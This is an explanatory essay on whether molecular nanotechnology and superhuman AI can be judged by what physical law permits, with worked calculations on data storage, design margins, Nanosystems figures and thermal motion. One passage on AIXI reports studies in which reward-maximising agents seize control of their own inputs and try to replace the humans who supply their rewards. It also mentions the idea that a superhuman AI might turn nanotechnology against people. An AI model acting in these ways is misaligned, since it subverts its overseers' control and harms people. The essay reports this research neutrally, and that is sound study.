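# Molecular nanotechnology as an analogy for superhuman intelligence: what physical law permits and what engineering has achieved

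## The argument and the two technologies it compares

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed manufacturing method in which molecular-scale machines would build products by controlling where each atom or molecule goes. Superhuman intelligence means ability above that of the best humans across most cognitive tasks. The two ideas come from different fields, but the same people have often written about both. Some of them argue that estimates of how far either technology could go should be based mainly on what known physical law permits, and much less on what engineers have built so far.

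Something is physically permitted if it is consistent with known physical law, whether or not anyone can design, build or afford it. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the example of a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond, which is much easier to describe than to make.

### Molecular nanotechnology

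Chemists usually make molecules by bringing large numbers of reactants together under chosen conditions and letting them join through random collisions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to building with LEGO by shaking a bag of bricks hard. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, want to place the bricks one at a time. The central step is mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds at chosen places by mechanically moving reactive molecules there. A tiny arm would hold a reactive molecule at its tip, bring it to one site on the workpiece, release it once a bond forms, and move to the next site. Living cells do something partly similar. The ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, joins amino acids in an order that the genes specify. But each amino acid is already a molecule of ten or more atoms, comparable to a pre-assembled set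 of LEGO bricks.

Many of the proposed products are diamondoid, which in this debate means made of stiff covalent solids such as diamond. Chemists use the word more narrowly, for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. A typical design is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a haemoglobin molecule.

Parts like these would go into larger machines, and the machines into factories. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, K. Eric Drexler (2006), the engineer who did most to develop the idea, describes a 10-kilogram factory that takes in simple chemicals and turns out 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. The product might be a stack of laptops with a billion processors each, or a package of a trillion cell-sized medical devices. Raw materials, at about a dollar a kilogram, would be the main cost. In the original 1986 edition, he had imagined "replicating assemblers",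 small machines that would build many things, including copies of themselves. He later concluded that tiny self-replicating machines were needlessly complex and inefficient, and that a desktop-sized factory would do the job better.

As of December 2026, nobody has built such a factory. Laboratories have carried out mechanosynthesis only on a very small scale, most recently in that year's carbon-placement experiments.

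### Superhuman intelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This has become the usual definition. Bostrom left open what such an intellect would consist of and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Because the definition requires breadth, it also excludes a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

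Any such definition assumes that intelligence can be compared between very different systems. The philosopher David Chalmers acknowledges in *The Singularity* (2010) that many people deny this, and he offers two ways around the difficulty. One is to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, which sets aside whether the machine really understands anything. The other is to drop the word "intelligence" and speak of particular capacities, such as programming ability, which are easier to compare.

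For a concrete picture, Yudkowsky and Soares ask their readers to imagine geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and can copy themselves and trade experiences. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another supplement to the same book, they show where a figure of that size comes from. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Suppose, generously, that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. Then, taking a billion operations a second, the ratio of speeds is

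10⁹ ÷ (10³ × 10²) = 10⁴,

or ten thousand to one. At that rate a machine would get through a year's worth of human thought in about 53 minutes. The estimate concerns speed alone. It assumes that somebody already knows how to make the machine think, and it leaves out any improvement in the quality of the thinking.

### Who drew the comparison

The physicist Richard Feynman addressed both subjects in a talk to the American Physical Society in December 1959. In *Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1959) set out to discuss what could be done on a very small scale "according to the laws of physics", leaving aside how to do it. He said "I am not inventing anti-gravity", which would require the laws to be different from what physicists believe, whereas he was describing what could be done if the laws are as believed. He ended with the arrangement of single atoms. As far as he could see, the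 principles of physics did not rule it out, and people had not done it "because we are too big".

A good part of the same talk was about computers. Feynman pointed out that he could recognise a face at once, from any distance and in any light, which no machine of the time could do. He said this was because the brain had vastly more elements than a computer. He thought computers with millions of times as many elements could make judgments and choose their own methods of calculation. Built from the parts of 1959, such a computer might be the size of the Pentagon and might need more germanium than the world had. It would also be slow, because signals cannot cross a large machine faster than light. The remedy was to make the elements smaller, and he saw nothing in physical law to prevent that. Feynman did not discuss machines cleverer than people, but he judged both small machines and capable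 computers by what physical law allows. Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* printed the talk in February 1960 as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the title by which most people know it.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) discusses both technologies at length, with a chapter on molecular manufacturing immediately before one on thinking machines in the part called "Profiles of the Possible". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in the foreword that people who had learned to stack atoms could assemble trillions of tiny processors into intelligent machines. This treats nanotechnology as a means of making AI rather than an analogy for it. Looking back in 2006, Drexler thought the time was right to combine existing molecular techniques into a path towards advanced manufacturing, but that major advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas.

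The analogy in its present form appears in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of AI. The essay responds to people who called molecular nanotechnology pseudoscience because no one had ever seen a nanofactory. Yudkowsky wrote that he sympathised with Drexler, partly because "I've never seen it, therefore it can't happen" would count equally against his own field. His main example was the Wright brothers. Before their flight, "all flying machines crash" was true of every case on record, but it was a shallow generalisation. A quantitative theory of aerodynamics that explained exactly how the earlier machines had crashed would also have predicted that the Wright Flyer would fly, and Yudkowsky held that such a deep theory takes precedence over the generalisation. He argued that, in the same way, the observation that nobody has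 seen an artificial nanomachine cannot overrule the physical models that engineers use to simulate a molecular gear.

He considered the possibility of a nanofactory a "best guess" rather than an established scientific belief. Nobody had calculated the synthesis and behaviour of an entire nanofactory atom by atom, and the case for it rested on abstract reasoning that might contain a mistake. He thought critics were free to look for that mistake within known physics, but not to declare a nanofactory impossible on a whim.

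One reader, Stuart, compared the two technologies in a reply under the essay. He asked of each whether something like it already exists, whether anyone understands how that thing works, and whether current methods could produce the technology without new concepts. On those tests he put Drexler's nanotechnology about where aviation stood in 1900, and AI where aviation stood in 1200, since intelligence exists but nobody understood it to any real extent. Later in the thread he withdrew the verdict on AI, saying that his own research had made him more optimistic.

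Luke Muehlhauser adapted Feynman's phrase "plenty of room at the bottom" for the title of a chapter in an e-book on AI. *Plenty of Room Above Us* describes the human level as a minor stop on the way to "the highest level of intelligence allowed by physics". Yudkowsky and Soares made the fullest use of the comparison in 2025. They take Feynman's calculations as evidence that reasoning from physical law can forecast technology decades ahead, and they reason about minds in the same way. They also suggest that a superhuman AI might invent nanotechnology and use it against people, but they say that this guess is not critical to their book's case. The analogy does not depend on it either.

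### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in order. Put together from their texts, it has five premises:

1. The lack of a working device does not show that the device is impossible.
2. Physical law permits machines that far outperform those that engineers have built.
3. The same is true of machines that think.
4. Human ability is not near the limit of what physical law permits.
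5. People tend, sooner or later, to build what physical law permits.

Premise 1 is Yudkowsky's point about flying machines. It removes an objection but gives no reason to think any particular machine is possible.

The positive reason has to come from calculation, and premise 2 sums up the results. Drexler calls this work exploratory engineering. It uses established physics and wide safety margins to analyze machines that nobody can yet build. The results are usually given as a gap, which is the ratio between permitted and achieved performance on one named measure. Achieved performance is what people have measured working devices doing by a stated date. Writers generally express the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

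In data storage, the gap between what physics permits and what engineers have built depends a good deal on what one measures. Feynman estimated that the world's great libraries held some 24 million books, or about 10¹⁵ bits. At the 100 atoms he allowed for each bit, all of it would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, or about 0.13 millimetres. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a modern two-terabyte memory card, which holds 17.6 trillion bits, a fifty-seventh as many, and they put the storage element inside it at 0.6 millimetres a side. Treated as a cube, that element has about a hundred times the volume of Feynman's cube, so the gap in bits per unit of volume is a factor of about 6,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude. If one counts the whole card, which measures about 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, the gap exceeds six orders of magnitude.

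Premise 3 applies the reasoning about molecular machines to minds. Chalmers supports it without appealing to nanotechnology. The brain, like every other organ, appears to be a system of parts that interact according to physical laws. If so, a close enough simulation of those parts would do roughly what the brain does, and would count as AI. The brain is therefore an existence proof, a working example that shows something is possible without showing how to make it. But it is an example of only human-level intelligence, so the argument needs another premise to reach superhuman intelligence.

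Muehlhauser's chapter mostly defends premise 4. He argues that the human level is an accident of evolution, set by constraints such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that can pass through a primate's birth canal. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second at most, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. A brain cannot quickly carry out a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. It cannot inspect or edit its own workings much, and nobody can enlarge it by adding hardware. Chalmers also thinks it unlikely that human processing is close to the physical limits. He notes that an opponent might argue that people are already as intelligent as a system can be, or that they are at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones. He finds neither idea very plausible at the outset.

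Feynman assumed something like premise 5 when he called atomic-scale control a development that "cannot be avoided". Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded. They say history suggests there is often some way to succeed when the feat is a concrete task in the world, nobody insists on a particular method, and physical law is known to permit it. A thousand failed aircraft designs do not matter if one works. They also say that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed.

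### Permission, headroom and attainment

People draw three different conclusions from these premises, often without saying which one they mean.

The permission claim is that physical law does not rule out superhuman intelligence. It depends on premise 3 and a weak form of premise 4, that human ability is not exactly at the limit. Given premise 1, the fact that nobody has seen such a machine does not count against the claim. Premise 2, about machines in general, supports the claim only by analogy, and a person who accepts Chalmers's argument from the brain does not need it.

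The headroom claim is that the limit lies far above human ability, which requires all of premise 4. Chalmers uses AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Physical law might permit AI+ but rule out AI++, in which case the permission claim would be true and the headroom claim false.

The attainment claim is that people will build what physical law permits within some stated time. It depends on the permission claim and premise 5, and also on the headroom claim if the machine is an AI++. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala asks separately how much more capable than humans AI could become and how easily anyone could acquire that capability. In his version of the attainment claim, Chalmers predicts AI++ only if there are no "defeaters", by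 which he means disasters, a lack of desire to build it, or active prevention.

None of the five premises contains a date. Bostrom wrote in 1998, about computer hardware, that studies of physical feasibility can show at best what will happen if people want it to, but not when. Writers who accept much the same premises have therefore given very different dates. The statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that runaway improvement in machine intelligence would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Bostrom argued for the first third of the twenty-first century. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

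## What "physically possible" means for a machine nobody has built

When people call an unbuilt machine "possible", they may mean any of at least five things. Evidence that a machine is possible in one sense is often no evidence that it is possible in another.

### Five meanings of "possible"

In the weakest sense, a machine is "physically possible" if nothing in known physics contradicts it. A review of Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* (2013) on the website Fourmilab gives the example of a particle accelerator that circles the Earth at the equator. It would take enormous sums and decades of work to build, but no law of physics rules it out. A perpetual-motion machine is not possible even in this sense, because it would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

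Finding no contradiction between a proposal and physical law is weaker than showing by calculation that the device would work, partly because a proposal can avoid contradiction by being vague. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler's programme, accepts that Drexler's proposals "do not obviously break physical laws" and then describes difficulties with them.

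A calculation needs a design specific enough to analyse. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes one such design, an artificial red blood cell that the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas worked out in 1998. It would be a pressure vessel of diamond or corundum, one micron across, with sensors, a tiny mechanical computer and a power supply that runs on glucose from the blood. Because Freitas chose a size, a material and a pressure, he could calculate how much oxygen the cell would carry, and other people can check his work for errors, though the calculation doesn't show how to make the cell.

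A machine is reachable if some sequence of steps leads to it from present tools, and people can carry out each step using the results of the one before. In *Nanosystems*, his main technical book, Drexler (1992) looks for such a sequence by working backwards from factories that build with diamondoid materials to smaller and simpler systems, then to softer machines that work in liquid, and finally to molecular blocks that come together through random motion. What is reachable also depends on the builder. In a giraffe, the nerve that links the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and comes back up, covering about fifteen feet. An engineer would route it directly, but natural selection can't easily do so because the change would take several mutations at once, each useless without the others.

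Some things that began as calculations now exist. Feynman offered $1,000 to the first person to shrink a page of print by a factor of 25,000. According to KQED's *50 years later still plenty of room at the bottom*, Stanford graduate student Tom Newman won the prize in the 1980s with the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

Finally, a machine may work and still not be worth building, because something else does the job better. In *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, Drexler and Pamlin (2013) discuss a set of eleven logic gates that other researchers had made from strands of DNA. The gates pass all five of their tests for a digital logic system, including that one gate's output can serve as another's input. But a gate takes hours to respond, which is too slow to compete with a silicon chip for ordinary computing. They contrast the DNA gates with a chemical "AND gate" from 1993, a molecule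 whose fluorescence changed when both hydrogen and sodium ions were present. Its inputs were ions and its output was light, so one gate could not drive another, and in fifteen years of research on similar devices, nobody connected two of them. Yet the devices made good sensors, and by 2008 a blood-analysis product that used them had sales of more than $50 million a year.

These five meanings can't be ranked so that satisfying one implies satisfying all the weaker ones. Anything that people have built must be consistent with physics and reachable, but it may be too complicated to analyse, and it may be something nobody wants. The permission claim about superhuman intelligence requires only consistency with physics. The attainment claim also requires a way to get there from current technology, and usually a reason for somebody to fund the work.

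### How exploratory engineering works

In exploratory engineering, which Drexler also calls theoretical applied science, the engineer begins by choosing a system simple enough to model. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, explains that he studied stiff, covalently bonded structures for this reason. Small errors in the calculated forces between atoms make little difference to how such a structure behaves. It also has few ways to bend or refold, so the modeller avoids the delicate energy balances that make proteins hard to predict. But stiff covalent structures are among the hardest things to synthesise. With present tools, Drexler writes, a researcher must choose between devices that are easier to make and devices that are easier to model.

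The next step is to use only established physics. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes the rule Drexler set himself in *Nanosystems*. Drexler rejected any device that lacked adequate support, including any that would need a material stronger than accepted physical models describe. That is much stricter than rejecting only devices that break a physical law.

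When a quantity is uncertain, the engineer takes a pessimistic value and adds a wide margin. Freitas calculated, on cautious assumptions, that the wall of his artificial blood cell would withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but he designed for only 1,000. With that hundredfold margin, the cell would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells.

Drexler applies a similar margin to heat, which makes molecules shake and can knock a part out of position. He typically requires an energy barrier of more than 50 kT between the right position and a wrong one, where kT is the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant and gives the scale of thermal energy. The chance of crossing the barrier on any one attempt is roughly

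e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²².

If the part makes ten trillion attempts a second, a typical rate for atomic vibrations, it will slip about once in 16 years.

The last step is to claim no more than a lower bound. Suppose that a machine's performance P increases with each of several quantities, such as the strength of its walls. If the engineer assumes values a₁, a₂, … that are no higher than the true values x₁, x₂, …, then

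P(a₁, a₂, …) ≤ P(x₁, x₂, …).

The real machine would do at least as well as the calculation. For example, Drexler analysed a computer with sliding diamond rods because rods were easier to model than electronics, although he did not think they were the best choice. Four years later he and Ralph Merkle calculated that a different design would give off one ten-thousandth as much heat per operation, though on less cautious assumptions.

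In a post that Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes, Drexler compares the method to conceptual design, the first phase of an ordinary engineering project, but says that it has a different purpose. Drexler and Pamlin spell out the differences:

| | Ordinary design | Exploratory engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing methods | Those available now | Future ones, estimated cautiously from physics |
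| Figures in the calculations | Typical performance of available parts | Lower bounds for parts that physics allows |
| Poorly understood effects | The designer may exploit them | The designer must avoid them |
| Main aim | High performance at low cost | Confidence and ease of analysis |
| Competition | The product must compete today | The product need never compete |
| Result | A design to refine and perhaps produce | An estimate of what future technology could do |

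A preliminary design will almost certainly contain mistakes. Drexler's answer is that engineers need only one design that works. In extracts from *Radical Abundance* in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, he points out that when scientists have several competing theories, all but one must be wrong, whereas engineers with several workable options are sure of success. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, repeat an example of his with numbers. A machine needs five subsystems, such as a motor and a vacuum pump. For each there are ten candidate designs, and each candidate has an even chance of working. The chance that at least one candidate works for every subsystem is

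(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995.

With only one candidate per subsystem, it would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

The high figure depends on the candidates failing independently. If each subsystem also has a one-in-ten chance of a shared flaw that rules out all ten candidates, the overall chance falls to about 59 per cent, and adding more candidates hardly helps. Freitas and Merkle argue that shared flaws are unlikely because there are vast numbers of possible robotic arms and chemical reactions. That is a good reply to an objection about one arm or reaction, but a weaker reply to an objection about all of them.

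### A landscape without dates

Drexler pictures the results of this work as a map of a landscape. His 2011 lecture was titled "Exploring a timeless landscape: physical law and the future of nanotechnology" (Oxford Martin School, 2011). One region contains what people have already done, and another contains what physics rules out. The region between them contains everything people could do if they knew how and could afford it. New tools let people travel further across the landscape but do not change its shape. The map would need correcting only if physicists turned out to be wrong about the laws.

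According to its summary, the lecture would answer only "a limited yet illuminating range of questions", and the landscape doesn't show when any technology will arrive. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, agrees with Drexler about what physical law allows but notes that we can infer little from it about how fast people will get there. He thinks Drexler's basic conclusions fit centuries of steady progress just as well as a sudden leap. Drexler also holds, in a maxim recorded in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, that "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." This is a claim about history, which calculations about gears or pressure vessels cannot establish.

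Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes estimating how long AI workers would need to develop a particular technology. People making such an estimate would first define the technology precisely and state how many workers there will be, how fast they will work and what equipment they will have. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size in weeks. Such an estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions about the workers, which cannot be derived from physical law.

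### Feynman's library in a speck of dust

Feynman used simple arithmetic to make two storage estimates in his 1959 talk, the first of them for print. The head of a pin is a sixteenth of an inch across, and if it were 25,000 times wider it would have the area of all the pages of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The whole encyclopaedia would therefore fit on the pin if a printer could make everything in it 25,000 times narrower and shorter. The finest dot the eye can make out on a page would then be about 8 nanometres wide, or 32 atoms across in an ordinary metal. It would cover about 1,000 atoms, which is enough to form a dot.

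Feynman's larger estimate was for a cube that would hold all the world's books. He replaced print with a code and used the whole volume of the material instead of just its surface. Storing 10¹⁵ bits at 100 atoms each takes 10¹⁷ atoms, and a cube 0.127 millimetres wide has a volume of about 0.00205 cubic millimetres. That leaves 0.02 cubic nanometres for each atom, about the space an atom takes up in solid silicon, so his arithmetic is sound.

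He also had evidence that 100 atoms per bit was a safe allowance, because living cells store genetic information in DNA using about 50 atoms per bit.

The factor of about 6,000 between this cube and a two-terabyte memory card comes from dividing two densities. If the card's storage element is a cube 0.6 millimetres a side, its volume is 0.216 cubic millimetres, and the densities are:

- Feynman's cube: 10¹⁵ ÷ 0.00205 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ bits per cubic millimetre
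- the card's storage element: 1.76 × 10¹³ ÷ 0.216 ≈ 8.1 × 10¹³ bits per cubic millimetre

Yudkowsky and Soares write that Feynman came "within three orders of magnitude" of what engineers later achieved, or a factor of at most 1,000. This is roughly right for bits per unit of area, where the shortfall is a factor of about 1,270. It would also be right for bits per unit of volume if the storage element were a flat chip a tenth of a millimetre thick.

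The comparison is also uneven because Feynman's cube is a block of material that holds information, with no room set aside for reading or writing it, while a memory card needs wiring and control circuits to find each bit. Part of the gap therefore reflects what a working memory needs rather than how far engineers have fallen behind.

### How a bound can fail

A calculation gives a lower bound on a machine's performance only if every assumption errs toward lower performance, and an upper bound only if they all err toward higher. If an analyst mixes the two, the result may be too high or too low.

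Freitas made this mistake when he estimated how quickly self-copying molecular machines could multiply. According to a note in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, he wrongly treated his result as an upper bound on their speed. He had assumed that radiation shielding would make up most of each machine's mass, based on an assumption in *Nanosystems* that Yudkowsky and Soares call false.

Overestimating the shielding does no harm to a lower bound on performance. The real machine would be lighter than the calculation allows, and therefore better. But a heavier machine takes longer to copy. If a machine has mass m and can assemble material at a rate r, one copy takes a time

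T = m ÷ r.

To find the shortest possible time, an analyst must use the lowest plausible mass and the highest plausible rate. If the mass is ten times too high, the calculated time is ten times too long, and real machines could beat the supposed speed limit. A generous value for r would shorten the calculated time, but nobody could tell which error was larger.

This mistake is easy to make because "conservative" can describe opposite assumptions. It is conservative to assume that a machine is heavy and slow when trying to show that it would work, but light and fast when estimating the most it could ever do. Anyone who borrows a conservative figure needs to know which question it was meant to answer.

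### Best guesses and scientific findings

Even a careful lower bound is a calculation about something nobody has tested. Yudkowsky's essay *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?* describes science as a protected pool of beliefs that have met especially strong standards. A conclusion reasoned from beliefs in the pool does not automatically join it, so Yudkowsky calls the nanofactory only a best guess. In his view, the belief that a nanofactory is possible will become scientific when somebody builds one, but it can be rational before then. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that whatever is not yet science must be pseudoscience.

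Before taking the idea seriously, one reader of the essay wanted Drexler to extrapolate from curves that experiments had already established. He pointed out that even this can fail, because a scaling law may hold over a long range and then bend when another effect takes over. This worry about exploratory engineering is reasonable, because the method excludes effects that physicists know they understand poorly but cannot exclude effects that nobody has thought of, and wide margins help only if those effects are smaller than the margin.

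Phoenix, who was research director at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, puts more of the burden on the critics. He argues that scientists should look for specific errors in Drexler's work and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try it. He adds that any scientist who declares molecular manufacturing impossible without naming such an error is probably behaving improperly. This is a fair reply to flat declarations of impossibility, but a critic may also doubt a long series of calculations without knowing which step is wrong, because long series of calculations often contain errors.

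The famous successes show that such chains can hold, but not how often they do. People who defend the method usually point to early calculations about rockets and communications satellites. Epoch AI uses both examples and admits that it selected them to make its point. It says the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts too, and no one has a complete list.

### Exploratory engineering applied to AI

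In *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and the AI researcher Bill Hibbard tried to apply the method to AI. They noted that engineers make software safe mainly through testing and mathematical verification, which they can apply only to a system that already exists. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to predict how whole classes of future AI systems would behave, using only the systems' mathematical structure. They acknowledged that this stretched Drexler's definition a little.

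Their main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised. A chess computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by working through every possible sequence of moves. AIXI does the same for life in general. It considers every computable way the world might be, each in the form of a computer program that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has a starting weight of

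2^(−ℓ(q)),

so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousand times less. This makes simple explanations the most likely ones at the outset. As observations come in, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the remaining programs.

No computer could run AIXI exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine which of them will eventually give an answer. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude the original model from exploratory engineering. Its design is precise enough to analyse, but physics does not permit such a machine. They include variants that assume the world contains only a finite amount of information, because a computer could in principle finish the calculation. The results they report do not depend on infinite computation.

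A finite calculation can still be too large to run. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ possible programs of up to 1,000 bits, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. Checking those programs one by one would be computable in the mathematical sense, but there would not be enough matter or time to do it. To be physically possible, a calculation must be computable and also fit within some limits on energy, memory and time.

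Most of the results concern what such agents would do, not how capable they would be. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take control of their own inputs to get the highest reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent dependent on people for its rewards would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Hibbard found that an agent avoids the problem if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and pursues a goal defined in terms of its own model of the world instead of an external reward signal. Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value from evidence about people's preferences.

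These results have the form "any agent with this structure will behave in this way". They hold for any implementation of the agent, but they apply to a real system only if it has that structure. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI is a useful route to human-level AI.

Drexler used exploratory engineering to find only lower bounds, whereas Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe it as the study of the "ultimate limits" of devices that nobody has yet built. Their paper establishes neither for intelligence. Freitas could calculate that his blood cell would carry at least 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one because he had a material, a pressure and a volume to work with. Muehlhauser and Hibbard give no comparable figure for how far a physically permitted machine could outperform a person. The only working version of AIXI they mention is an approximation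 that could play Pac-Man and other simple games.

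## What physics permits for molecular machines, and the objections

Drexler made his detailed case for molecular machines in *Nanosystems*. Seven of its chapters cover physical principles such as positional uncertainty and energy loss, six cover components and whole systems, and only two cover how to develop them from present technology. So the book is mainly about what physics permits, and most of the arguments over it are about whether Drexler got that right.

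### The figures in *Nanosystems*

The book opens with thirteen capabilities that Drexler considered both physically possible and practically realizable. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, an overview from 2015, reprints the list. These are the main ones:

| Capability | Figure |
|---|---|
| Positioning of reactive molecules | to about 0.1 nm |
| Placement operations | more than 10⁶ per second for each device |
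| Assembly of a 1 kg object | less than 10⁴ seconds, or 2.8 hours |
| Volume of a logic gate | about 10⁻²⁶ m³, a cube roughly 2 nm a side |
| Switching of a logic gate | about 0.1 ns, giving off less than 10⁻²¹ J |
| Computing efficiency | 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt |
| Cooling | about 10⁵ W from one cubic centimetre |
| Electric motors and generators | more than 10¹⁵ W per cubic metre |
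| Tensile strength of large components | more than 5 × 10¹⁰ Pa |

The high operating rates come from the machines' small size. A part that moves at the same speed but travels a millionth as far can repeat its motion a million times as often. If the tip of a molecular arm travels 100 nanometres at a tenth of a metre per second, much slower than walking pace, each movement takes a microsecond, a rate of a million operations per second.

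*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) gives the size of the book's robotic arm as 4 million atoms. If the arm places one atom per operation, at a million operations per second, it handles its own mass of material in four seconds. A factory that makes its own mass of products in an hour would therefore need only about a thousandth of its mass to be arms. But a single arm would need more than a trillion years to place the 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram of carbon.

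The work therefore has to be divided among enormous numbers of devices. Freitas and Merkle describe the book's design for a factory that takes in a solution of small organic molecules and makes an object of about one kilogram, 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. The machinery first sorts and orients the molecules. Mill-like mechanisms then join them into small blocks, and arms join the blocks into bigger ones. The process has ten stages, with larger machines assembling larger parts at each stage, an arrangement called convergent assembly. The factory would give off about 1.1 kilowatts of heat, or 1.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product.

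Rintamaki is sceptical of the throughput figure. Nobody is close to achieving convergent assembly, and he thinks the combined losses in motors, gearboxes and sensors could be much greater than Drexler estimated.

The computing figures are for a machine made of sliding rods. A knob on one rod either blocks or clears the path of a knob on another, much as one transistor controls the current through the next. Each gate operation gives off less heat than the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit (about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature). Physical law allows this because a rod can slide back to where it started without erasing anything.

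Several of the figures are consistent with each other. At 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, each instruction uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules, enough for 100,000 gate operations. The list also includes a compact computer that carries out 10²¹ instructions per second. At that efficiency it would draw 10⁵ watts, the amount of heat the cooling system is supposed to remove from a cubic centimetre. But this consistency doesn't confirm the starting figure, and Rintamaki could not find an explicit calculation for it in the book. He adds that later work on nanomechanical computing found sources of friction that Drexler had not included.

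A figure that is possible for one component may also be impossible for a whole machine. If the motors were 99 per cent efficient, then at 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre they would give off 10¹³ watts per cubic metre as heat, a hundred times what the cooling system can remove. Motors at full power could therefore fill no more than about 1 per cent of a cooled machine. Rintamaki finds the motor figure believable for a microscopic device but not for a large block of motors. Overall, he thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests.

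### How far heat moves a molecular arm

Early critics said quantum uncertainty would make molecular machines unreliable. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, heat is the more serious limit. Heat makes a molecular arm vibrate, and the arm can put a molecule in the right place only if its tip moves much less than the distance to the nearest wrong place.

To estimate the wandering, treat the arm as a spring with stiffness kₛ. Pushing the tip a distance x to one side stores an energy of ½kₛx². At temperature T, heat gives this motion an average energy of ½kT. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement:

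x = √(kT ÷ kₛ).

Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* uses the same classical formula. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so for a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre

x = √(4.1 × 10⁻²¹ ÷ 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ m,

or 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, more than seven times as far. A spring of this stiffness would seem soft in everyday life, since a ten-gram weight would stretch it by a centimetre.

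The typical displacement matters less than the rare large ones. In this model the displacements follow a bell curve, which gives the chance that the tip is badly out of place along one direction at any given moment:

| Stiffness | Typical displacement | Off by more than half a bond length | Off by more than a full bond length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 1 in 4 | 1 in 60 |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 6,400 | 4 in 10¹⁴ |
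| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 10²⁶ |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 newtons per metre reduces the typical displacement by less than a third, but it makes an error of a full bond length about four trillion times rarer. This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials such as diamond. Freitas and Merkle point out that the whole loop has to be stiff, from the tip through the arm and its base to the workpiece. If the arm and the workpiece's support each have a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, their combined stiffness is only 10.

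Quantum uncertainty adds much less spread in position than thermal motion does. Even at absolute zero, a mass m on a spring of stiffness kₛ has a spread of √(ħ ÷ 2√(kₛm)), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a single carbon atom held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the spread is about 0.011 nanometres, roughly half the thermal figure. For an arm with the mass of a million carbon atoms, it is about 0.0003 nanometres.

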